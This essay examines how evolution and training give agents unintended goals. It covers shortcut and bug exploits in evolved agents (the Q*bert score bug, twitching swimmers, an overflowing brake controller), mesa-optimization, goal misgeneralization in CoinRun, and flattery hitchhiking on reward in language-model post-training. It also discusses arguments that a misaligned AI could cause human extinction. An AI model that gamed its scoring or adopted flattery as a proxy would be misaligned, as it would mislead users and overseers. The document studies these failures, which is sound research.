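Evolved bees in a study by Niv and colleagues showed a preference that nobody had selected for. They chose between flowers of one colour that always held 0.5 microlitres of nectar and flowers of another colour that held 1 microlitre half the time and were otherwise empty. The average was the same, but the bees clearly preferred the reliable colour. Suppose a bee expects 1 microlitre from the unreliable colour. One empty flower lowers its estimate to 0.2, which is below 0.5, so the bee switches to the other colour and rarely returns to correct its estimate. Bees that had evolved with two completely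 reliable colours showed the same preference.

Nothing in the bees' networks represents risk, though an observer might conclude that the bees dislike it. Their inner goal, as far as they have one, is nectar, and the researchers supplied that goal. Evolution could disconnect the nectar signal from the network but could not reverse or replace it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can assemble a working learner from suitable parts, but it gives little evidence about which objective a learner would acquire.

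### Cheaper ways to get the score

Variety favours learning only if no simpler trick works across all the variations. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune ran into such a trick while evolving networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The networks saw one item at a time, decided whether to eat it, and received a reward or punishment if they did. In each generation the program chose at random which items were poisonous, so the networks could not inherit the answers.

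Lehman and colleagues report that some very successful networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed, including which item was in front of them. The items had always alternated between food and poison, so a network could get everything right by remembering only its last result and reversing it. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order of the items.

The published study, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), presented food items in random order. Each day included two nutritious items and two poisonous ones, so a network that ate every second item would on average eat one of each, no better than chance. The networks did evolve to learn, and those that evolved with a penalty for each connection learned faster and forgot less. A preference for small networks helped learning once the shortcut was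 removed, but it does not protect against shortcuts, because a network that uses one may be smaller than a network that learns.

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, found a more elaborate substitute for learning in Avida. Their organisms followed winding trails of food and could sense food and turn signals only on the square they occupied. Every new square on the trail doubled an organism's bonus, and every step off it cancelled one doubling. Since nothing marked the end of the trail, the researchers thought the best strategy was to go one step past the end and stop.

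One of 50 populations did better. On trails that turned right, its organisms reached the last square and turned back without leaving the trail. Lehman and colleagues describe the organism as stopping exactly at the end, but the original paper shows it retracing its steps. The code responsible was a loop of 16 instructions that added 1 to a counter at every step and ended when the counter reached 128, after 127 steps.

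The organism got its counter's limit, 128, by reading the position of one of the loop's instructions in its own genome. Around generation 9,625, a mutation inserted an instruction earlier in the genome and moved the loop's instruction to position 128. The right-turning trails had 127 steps after their third turn, which the researchers had not intended.

When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar trail, it got stuck in a loop and failed to reproduce. It remembered how many steps it had taken, but it had inherited the number at which to turn and could not change that number through experience.

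### Telling memory, learning and search apart

To tell memory, learning and search apart, an experimenter has to change something different for each.

| Ability | What the agent does | What to change | Evidence of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps information from one step to the next | The stored information, with the surroundings left alone | Its later behaviour changes to match |
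| Learning | Adjusts its behaviour according to results | Which choices bring rewards, partway through a life | It switches to the better choice without further evolution |
| Search | Considers possible actions before choosing one | Its internal record of a future action | Its present action changes to fit the new plan |

The bees pass the test for learning. They don't need to search in any interesting sense, because they can choose between two stored estimates without predicting what will happen next. The networks that relied on alternating food fail the test for learning, because they would keep alternating no matter which foods became poisonous.

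Behaviour can also be evidence of search. An agent that searches may solve an unfamiliar puzzle at the first attempt, and do better with more time to think. But a large collection of learned habits could produce either result, so the best evidence comes from changing a plan inside the agent. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with networks trained by gradient descent.

### Learning inside a trained transformer

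Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that they do this by running a small learning algorithm internally. It shows how a single simplified layer could perform one step of gradient descent, and gives evidence that trained transformers contain this construction.

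The idea is easiest to see with one number in and one number out. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3 whose partner is missing. A learner could guess that *y* = *wx*, start with *w* = 0, and take one step to reduce its squared error on the examples. This sets

*w* = *η* × Σ *xᵢyᵢ*, so its answer for a new *x* is *η* × Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢx*).

With *η* = 0.2, *w* is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and the answer is 6. The second expression adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its question matches the new one. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, computes this kind of sum. The step is also the delta rule for a simple network whose output starts at zero. Evolving formulas, as Chalmers did, can therefore lead to the same learning rule as gradient descent.

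Nobody programs this algorithm into the transformer. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes it as a by-product of training and calls it mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces one step of gradient descent for data of a certain kind, but that in general the trained transformer does something else. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple tasks with correct answers, but very limited for more complex ones.

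The inner algorithm does have an objective, which is to reduce error on the examples in the input. This is closely related to the training objective, but distinct from it, since the training objective concerns the next prediction. An algorithm that fits a line to some numbers has no preference about anything outside those numbers.

### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to develop something like search. The strong chess program Leela contains a network that can suggest a move without the program's usual search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

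They used activation patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded in another situation and seeing how the output changes. Patching had unusually large effects at the squares that pieces would move to later in the correct solution. So the network's choice of its next move depended on information about later moves.

This shows look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, roughly the network's general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead.

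### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push may make a level impossible. The evidence comes from a network that uses a design Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. But the designers gave it memory and three rounds of computation before each move, and both should make search easier to learn.

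In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans by training simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. When they made the network wait for five steps at the start of a level, the plans decoded this way became more accurate, and some changed after running into an obstacle.

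Finally, the researchers changed the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally took the short route. The researchers altered its activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer they altered, the player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, and the box took its long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in at most 34% of cases.

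Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. For each square of the board, the network has signals that stand for moving a box up, down, left or right. Its weights extend these signals one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two parts of a path meet. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it. If two paths remain, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

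To check that these signals held the plan, the researchers erased what the signals had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the network's other signals. They also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained on boards 10 squares wide solve a level 40 squares wide. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same main components.

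This is an internal search by any reasonable standard. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Whether the planner has its own objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They compare the network's path signals to a value function, an internal estimate of how good each action is, and note that it differs from the reward used in training. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so the network should rate short routes above long ones, but its path signals do not represent length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two halves of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

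The network also delays when that helps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. The pauses lower its score, but extra thinking time raises the share of levels it solves. An observer might credit the network with both a willingness to stop and think and a dislike of long routes, though at least the second is a side effect of how fast the signals spread.

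The difference from the training reward is real but harmless, and it is weaker evidence of a separate goal than it may appear. Ackley and Littman's agents had a separate evaluator, whereas in the Sokoban network the same signals store a plan and determine how strongly it competes with other plans. The weights that start paths at the targets are the closest thing the network has to a stored goal. A stricter test would be to change those weights so that paths start at another kind of square, and see whether the network then pushes boxes there.

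## Which results are artifacts of the setup

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other Sokoban networks, so the planning did not depend on one training run. But all the networks had the same basic design, with memory and several rounds of computation before each move. A network without these might never have learned to plan.

A result is an *artifact* if it disappears when someone changes an incidental feature of the experiment, meaning one that the claim drawn from the experiment doesn't mention. For example, a network's design is incidental to the claim "networks that learn from rewards learn to plan", but not to the claim "networks of this design learn to plan". The same result can therefore be an artifact with respect to a broad claim and good evidence for a narrow one.

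Moving an evolved creature, unchanged, into the altered setup can give a different answer from running evolution again there, as some faulty simulators show.

### Creatures that depended on a bug

Karl Sims also evolved creatures that swam. His simulator divided time into short steps and at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should keep the same energy for ever, but Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

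1 + (*ωh*)²,

where *h* is the length of the step in seconds and *ω* is 2π divided by the time one bounce takes. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes 6.3 seconds per bounce gains about 1% more energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times as fast gains about 170%. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

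The twitching was an artifact of the setup, but the evolution of swimming was not. Sims's published system uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step accordingly. A twitching creature should lose its advantage in that system, but new runs still evolved swimmers. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a version built on a commercial physics engine, which again produced swimmers and crawlers.

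Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few. Longer steps let a cell sink further into the ground before the simulator pushed it back out, and these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the robots' minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The gaits became more realistic, but it is unclear which of the three changes mattered.

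In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the value became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force instead. If it had stored larger numbers, the same controllers would have scored terribly.

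The scoring bug in the Atari game Q\*bert was in the game itself. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved networks that played eight Atari games from the screen image. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered versions of a network and combined the best 50 into the next one. One network finished the first level of Q\*bert and then jumped about, apparently at random. The platforms flashed, the game did not move on to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

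The researchers could not explain the bug, but they varied the start of each game by adding up to 30 idle moves. The same network then got a low score in 22 of 30 games. Its average of 263,242 describes its play poorly because it combines about eight very high scores with 22 low ones.

Another network repeatedly jumped off the platform so that an enemy would follow it and die. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the jump cost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game did not count the lost life. Ending each game at the first lost life would test the two explanations, because the trick would disappear if the jump costs a life and survive if the game doesn't count the loss.

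### Why an artifact can still matter

Fixing a bug removes the trick that depended on it, but another trick often takes its place. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next solutions broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

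Each of these tricks is specific to one piece of software, but their recurrence shows that selection favours whatever scores well and often reaches a flaw more easily than a real solution. But some fixes work. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls instead. Nobody knows how often a fix leads to a new trick, because these cases come from a collection of surprising results.

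Artifacts can also create a false appearance of purpose. Mutations in Peter Krcah's system could shrink a creature's body parts but never delete them. When a large block got in the way of one creature's swimming, evolution shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm. This left a tiny fin on the creature's back that seemed carefully placed.

Researchers can also wrongly dismiss a result as an artifact. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, studied digital organisms that released a substance that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. When this fitness penalty rose, most populations lost the genes for the substance, but some kept them every time the experiment was repeated from the same starting population. In those populations, these genes often overlapped with genes essential to the organism's metabolism, so few mutations could remove them without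 damaging the essential genes. Frénoy assumed that this was an uninteresting artifact of the software until colleagues pointed out that overlapping genes also exist in nature.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Evolution on real hardware can also produce artifacts. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using up to 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. The task was hard because each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit told the tones apart perfectly.

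Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson's measurements suggest that the circuit depended less on its surroundings than Lehman and colleagues imply when they describe it as working only at the laboratory's temperature and exploiting peculiarities of that particular chip. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, and began to make errors when the chip was at 23.5°C or 43°C. When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.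 Only a small part of the original circuit's success was therefore an artifact of its location on the chip.

The experiment used only one chip. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked in all these conditions.

### Noise and the reality gap

Robot designers face a similar problem, known as the reality gap, when a controller that works in simulation fails on a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated a small two-wheeled robot using measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved neural networks in the simulation and loaded them onto the real robot. Across 30 runs, they varied the task and the amount of random noise in the simulation, then judged by eye how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.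 Each figure in the table is the average match, out of 10, for five runs.

| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the groups small, but individual robots show why the noise mattered. In the simulation without noise, one network always turned exactly 90 degrees and circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it strayed off course and hit objects on the side where it was blind.

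Too much noise caused a different failure. One network drove forwards only when both of its light sensors gave a strong enough reading, and when the robot faced the light, they did so only because of the extra noise. On the real robot, the network jittered from side to side, approached the light very slowly and sometimes backed away from it. Adding noise therefore does not always make a result more robust, because a controller can come to depend on the noise.

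Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, divides a simulation into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions the designer has chosen to model as a basis for the behaviour, such as how a sensor reading changes with distance. The *implementation aspects* are details the program needs to run but that correspond to nothing real, like the force that pushed Cheney's robots out of the ground. A controller will work in reality if it relies only on the base set and can tolerate errors in the designer's model of it. Designers can change the implementation aspects at random between trials so that any controller that relies on them scores badly.

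Jakobi tested the approach with two very crude simulations. One produced a controller that performed a simple memory task on a real robot, and the other produced a controller that steered a real robot towards a triangle instead of a square in very noisy conditions. A simulation can therefore leave out or misrepresent a great deal and still give results that hold outside it.

Jakobi could check the results by loading the controllers onto a robot. Researchers have no equivalent check for an evolved liking for food or movement, so they have to rely on less direct tests.

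### Drift, luck and tuning

Comparing a result with drift shows whether random mutation could have produced it without selection. In Kanagawa and Doya's experiment, the comparison is evidence that selection shaped the food reward, but it is less conclusive for the movement reward.

*Repetition across seeds* shows whether a result was luck. A seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, so a new seed produces different mutations. Richard Lenski and colleagues ran many populations in Avida to see whether organisms would evolve the ability to check if two numbers were equal. In about half of them, organisms did, using between 17 and 43 instructions, so the ability recurred but the method varied. The step counter that Grabowski and colleagues described evolved in only one of their runs, which shows that evolution can produce such a counter but not that it usually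 does.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a result occurs. One of the three Q\*bert runs found the million-point bug, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 1% to 91%. The strong liking for movement evolved in two of Kanagawa and Doya's five runs, which gives an interval of about 5% to 85%. More seeds would narrow these ranges but would not expose a fault that every run shares, such as the one that could have let Cheney's robots evolve to vibrate with any seed.

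A result is *sensitive to tuning* if it depends on numbers that the experimenter adjusted by hand. Thompson, for example, had to calibrate the score for the tone circuit, because otherwise circuits that merely copied their input to their output received a small positive score and evolution could not get past them. The final circuit is still a real result, but the need for calibration means that such circuits are harder to evolve than the successful run alone suggests.

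Kanagawa and Doya set their agents' energy use by counting how many of ten trial populations died out. The table gives their results and a calculation of how long one item of food would last.

| Energy used per step at rest | Extra energy per unit of force | Steps per item at rest | Steps per item at full power | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (chosen) | 0.00002 (chosen) | 1,000 | 307 | 0 of 10 |
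| 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 667 | 266 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 1,000 | 228 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.002 | 0.00002 | 500 | 235 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 1,000 | 181 | 10 of 10 |

This tuning is fairly innocent, because the researchers were looking for a world in which populations survived and did not try one setting after another until agents evolved the rewards they expected. But the setting they chose may have affected which rewards evolved. Agents that are rewarded for moving tend to push hard, which uses energy, so a strong reward for movement may last only where pushing uses little energy. When pushing used 50% more energy, half of the trial populations died out.

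The trials do not show how already evolved agents would fare in the harsher worlds. Each began with agents whose reward weights were close to zero and ran for about a million steps, a tenth as long as the main experiment. A population that had already evolved to like food might survive where these died. Researchers could move the agents that like movement into a world where pushing uses 50% more energy, let them evolve for many more generations, and see whether their descendants still like movement.

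### Goals whose form was fixed in advance

Even a result that passes these tests may depend heavily on the experimenter's choices. Kanagawa and Doya wrote the reward formula in advance, and evolution could change its weights but not add a term. Their experiment is therefore evidence about what agents come to find rewarding, and how strongly, but not about whether evolution would produce a reward function at all.

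A fixed formula also prevents some goals from evolving. For example, the agents that ran into deadly pitfalls could not evolve a preference for being near a pitfall without touching it. If a new formula allowed that preference and the agents stopped running into pitfalls, the deaths would be an artifact of the original formula.

### What simple worlds can settle

The usual defence of simple worlds is that they let researchers isolate causes. Kanagawa and Doya could keep moving the food from corner to corner without changing the rules for energy, birth and death, then compare the rewards that evolved. No one could do this with the ancestors of a living animal. Lehman and colleagues also argue that digital evolution is real evolution, not "only a simulation", because the programs actually replicate, vary and undergo selection, even if their world is artificial.

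Jakobi and colleagues agree that abstract models can be very useful for exploring some aspects of how robots control themselves. But they warn that such models can lead researchers to study problems that don't exist in the real world and ignore problems that do.

Jakobi's distinction between the two parts of a simulation may help identify which results should apply more widely. The food reward helped the forager with twelve days to live because births were rare and its life was short. Many animals face the same conditions, so the explanation could apply to them. The liking for pitfalls may depend on the shape of one formula, so there is little reason to expect it in creatures whose rewards work differently.

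Isolating a cause also limits the result to agents that can do very little else. A richer agent might have many goals that affect one another, or understand the process that selects it. Kanagawa and Doya's agents had a few reward weights and could not represent how selection worked, so the fact that they never schemed against it is no evidence about agents that can represent it.

Experiments in simple worlds also cannot show how often more complex agents would acquire unexpected goals. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, just moving the food changed how often agents evolved a positive reward for movement.

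## Whether gradient descent forms goals as selection does

Today's language models are trained by gradient descent, not evolution. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of a network's weights would affect its error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. Evolution makes changes at random and keeps those that help. In the simplest case, the two methods change a network in nearly the same way, which is one reason to think findings about evolved goals might apply to trained networks. But that case leaves out most of what gave the evolved agents their goals.

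### From random changes to a gradient

An evolution strategy is a kind of digital evolution that keeps one set of network weights, *x*, tries many random variations of it, and moves *x* towards the variations that score well. Let *F*(*x*) be the score, and let *ε* be a random change to the weights, drawn for each weight from a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*². If the changes are small,

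*F*(*x* + *ε*) ≈ *F*(*x*) + *ε* · ∇*F*(*x*),

where the gradient ∇*F*(*x*) lists how steeply the score rises with each weight. Now multiply both sides by *ε* and average over many random changes. The first term on the right disappears, because *ε* averages zero. In the second term, the square of each weight's change averages *σ*², while the products of changes to different weights average zero. This leaves

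∇*F*(*x*) ≈ 𝔼[*F*(*x* + *ε*) *ε*] / *σ*².

So an experimenter can estimate the gradient by multiplying each random change by the score it earned and averaging the results.

Suppose a network has a single weight *x*, currently 1, and its score is −(*x* − 3)², which is highest at *x* = 3. Raising the weight by 0.1 gives a score of −3.61, and lowering it by 0.1 gives −4.41. Multiplying each score by its change and averaging the results gives (−0.361 + 0.441) / 2 = 0.04. Dividing that by 0.1² gives 4, which is the exact slope of the score at *x* = 1.

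With larger changes, the formula gives the gradient of the average score across variations around *x*, which can differ from the gradient at *x*. The method may then move toward a broad hill instead of a higher but narrower peak, because most variations of a network on the narrow peak score much lower.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a similar result for a procedure with just one network and no population. Each step adds a random number to every weight. If the network's error, or loss, *U* does not rise, the network keeps the change. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the network keeps the change with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), where a larger *β* makes the rule stricter. For small changes, the weights then follow

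d*x*/d*t* = −(*β**σ*²/2) ∇*U*(*x*) + random noise,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of *β**σ*²/2, plus noise. If the rule rejects every change that raises the loss, the weights still drift downhill, against the gradient of the loss, but at a speed that no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The noise can be large. With *β* = 10, *σ* = 0.01 and a slope of 1, a weight drifts downhill by an average of 0.0005 per step, while its typical random movement is 0.01, or 20 times as much. Because the random movements partly cancel out, the total drift matches the typical net random movement after about 400 steps.

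The proof assumes a fixed loss, small independent changes to all the weights, and this rule for accepting them. The match with ordinary gradient descent holds on average over many runs from the same starting point. Whitelam and colleagues compare their result to the proofs that a large enough network can represent any smooth function. Those proofs show what networks can do in principle without explaining how to solve any given problem.

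### What the equivalence leaves out

The proof does not cover schemes in which networks in a population communicate or mutations change a network's structure. Recombination, in which a child mixes two parents' genomes, can also break the link with the gradient, because the child may be far from both parents. Suppose a network has two weights and scores perfectly when their product is 1. Parents (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do, but a child with one weight from each has a product of −1.

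There is also no fixed loss when agents evolve together. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, whether fear of predators helped prey depended partly on how well the predators hunted, and the predators were evolving too.

The proof does not cover genomes that specify a learner instead of a finished network, which is its most important omission for the origin of goals. Kanagawa and Doya's genomes held a few reward weights, and a separate learning algorithm turned the rewards into behaviour. If small mutations follow a gradient there, it is the gradient of average fitness with respect to the rewards. Gradient descent on a language model instead changes the weights that produce the behaviour. The proof therefore suggests that evolving a finished network, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did with their Atari players, resembles training one, but it does not suggest that training gives a network drives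 the way evolution gave them to animals.

### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution as an analogy but cautioned that it might not hold up under scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which provides almost no energy, and they have invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training, like evolution, selects for outward results without determining which preferences produce them. They conclude that a very capable AI would almost certainly want things its developers never intended, and that humanity would not survive the AI's pursuit of those things.

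The argument depends on three premises: evolution selected people for genetic fitness, people ended up pursuing other things, and training shares whatever feature of evolution caused the mismatch. Critics have challenged all three.

In the 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits in particular places, such as thick fur in the cold, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. On this view, people who enjoy food, status and their children's company are still doing what selection favoured, and a trained system should mostly go on doing the specific things that training reinforced.

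One reply to Sotala is that AI developers do have a target, whether or not evolution had one. Digital experiments support this reply, because mismatched goals also appear when someone specifies the target. Singh and colleagues defined fitness as the number of worms eaten, yet the best reward function they found mostly rewarded novelty. Sotala's point still weakens the idea that human goals diverged from a target that evolution had.

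Jacob Cannell accepts the target but denies that people missed it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Cannell points out that there are about eight billion people, which makes humans an enormous success by evolution's measure. Contraception has not changed that so far.

One reply is that the success may not last, since birth rates in many countries are now too low to replace the population. Another is that a single surviving species is a biased sample, because a species whose drives had led to its extinction would not be here to observe. The distinction between a drive that differs from fitness and one that harms it explains much of the disagreement. Human drives clearly differ from fitness, but whether they harm it depends on the environment. In Bailey's simulation, for example, collecting useless coins became fatal only as coins became plentiful. Cannell's evidence shows that human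 drives have worked well so far, but it offers less reassurance about systems that enter new conditions quickly.

### What in training corresponds to a genome

The most serious objections concern the premise that training resembles evolution in the relevant way. Steven Byrnes, in the 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes two ways to build an advanced AI. In one, an outer search discovers a learning algorithm, which then does the real learning, much as evolution produced brains. In the other, engineers write the learning algorithm, and it learns about the world directly. Byrnes expects the second, in which case the engineers' code corresponds to the genome and training corresponds to a brain's learning during one lifetime.

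Chalmers's evolved learning rules fit Byrnes's first description, since evolution had to discover how the networks should learn. Modern developers don't need to evolve a learning rule because they already have gradient descent. Ackley and Littman's agents also model how rewards evolve, rather than how a network trains on rewards that someone has chosen. A single agent's life, during which its evaluation network never changed, is the part of their experiment most like ordinary training.

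But an inner search can form even when nobody tries to produce one, as it did in the Sokoban network. Byrnes's comparison also allows for mismatched goals, because a learner that receives rewards does not automatically want the rewards or what the person giving them intended. A person, for example, can learn to value money for what it buys and keep hoarding it after there is nothing left to buy.

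Quintin Pope raises a related objection in another 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution could shape people's learning rules and inherited rewards, but before culture, hardly any of what one person learned passed to the next generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts on the network that people will use, so trainers can correct its behaviour directly. Pope has also argued that someone who likes ice cream is a new learner who came to like it by eating it, not a mind that trained in the ancestral environment and then malfunctioned in the modern one.

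The forager that finds plentiful food which prevents reproduction fits Pope's description, because every newborn learns afresh from an old reward in a new environment. Gradient descent does remove one cause of proxy drives, because a trainer can score every attempt, while an animal may wait most of its life for an offspring. But changed conditions remain a problem. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it, so it can carry habits into a new environment more rigidly than any newborn animal would.

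Not all supporters of the original analogy think today's models bear it out. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Trained networks can now provide more direct evidence than human history.

### Right in training, wrong afterwards

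The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent trained to play it with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar failure outside games, in which a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

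The CoinRun result counters part of Pope's objection, because gradient descent had acted directly on the network that later failed. It is weaker evidence of an inner goal. The network appeared to have the goal "run right", but a set of reflexes could produce the same behavior without anything in the network that rates being further right as better.

More training helps only if it includes cases that separate the two goals. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent on a grid had to reach some cheese by the shortest path. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the other episodes. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in a third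 phase.

With each phase, the agent came closer to the best possible score and the network's estimated complexity rose. Training therefore found a simple wrong goal before a more complex right one. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading for the corner would have earned a perfect score, so learning the right goal could not have improved it.

### Traits that spread along with reward

After language models have learned to imitate text, developers now train them further by reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely. This resembles selection, with attempts in place of organisms.

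Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the resemblance is mathematically exact in one respect. Let *s* measure how much of some trait an answer has, and let *ω* be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

Δ*T* = 𝔼[*ωs*] − 𝔼[*s*] = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

The second step works because *ω* averages 1. Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. This is a simplified form of the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The full equation has another term for cases where the same answer's trait score changes, which can happen if *s* measures activity inside the model.

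The table shows an invented model before and after one update that rewards only correctness.

| Answer | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

Flattery rises from 50% to 52%, although the grader doesn't score it, because correct answers happened to be flattering more often than incorrect ones. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which were bred only for tameness but also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

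In their main experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Across runs, the hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a further set of runs had no hints. After 100 updates, the researchers tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the others followed hardly any.

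Following hints was itself rewarded, so it was not a byproduct like a fox's ears. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, and a model that is poor at arithmetic may have had nothing better. This makes hint-following more like the forager's taste for food, a stand-in that was useful in training but not after the hints changed.

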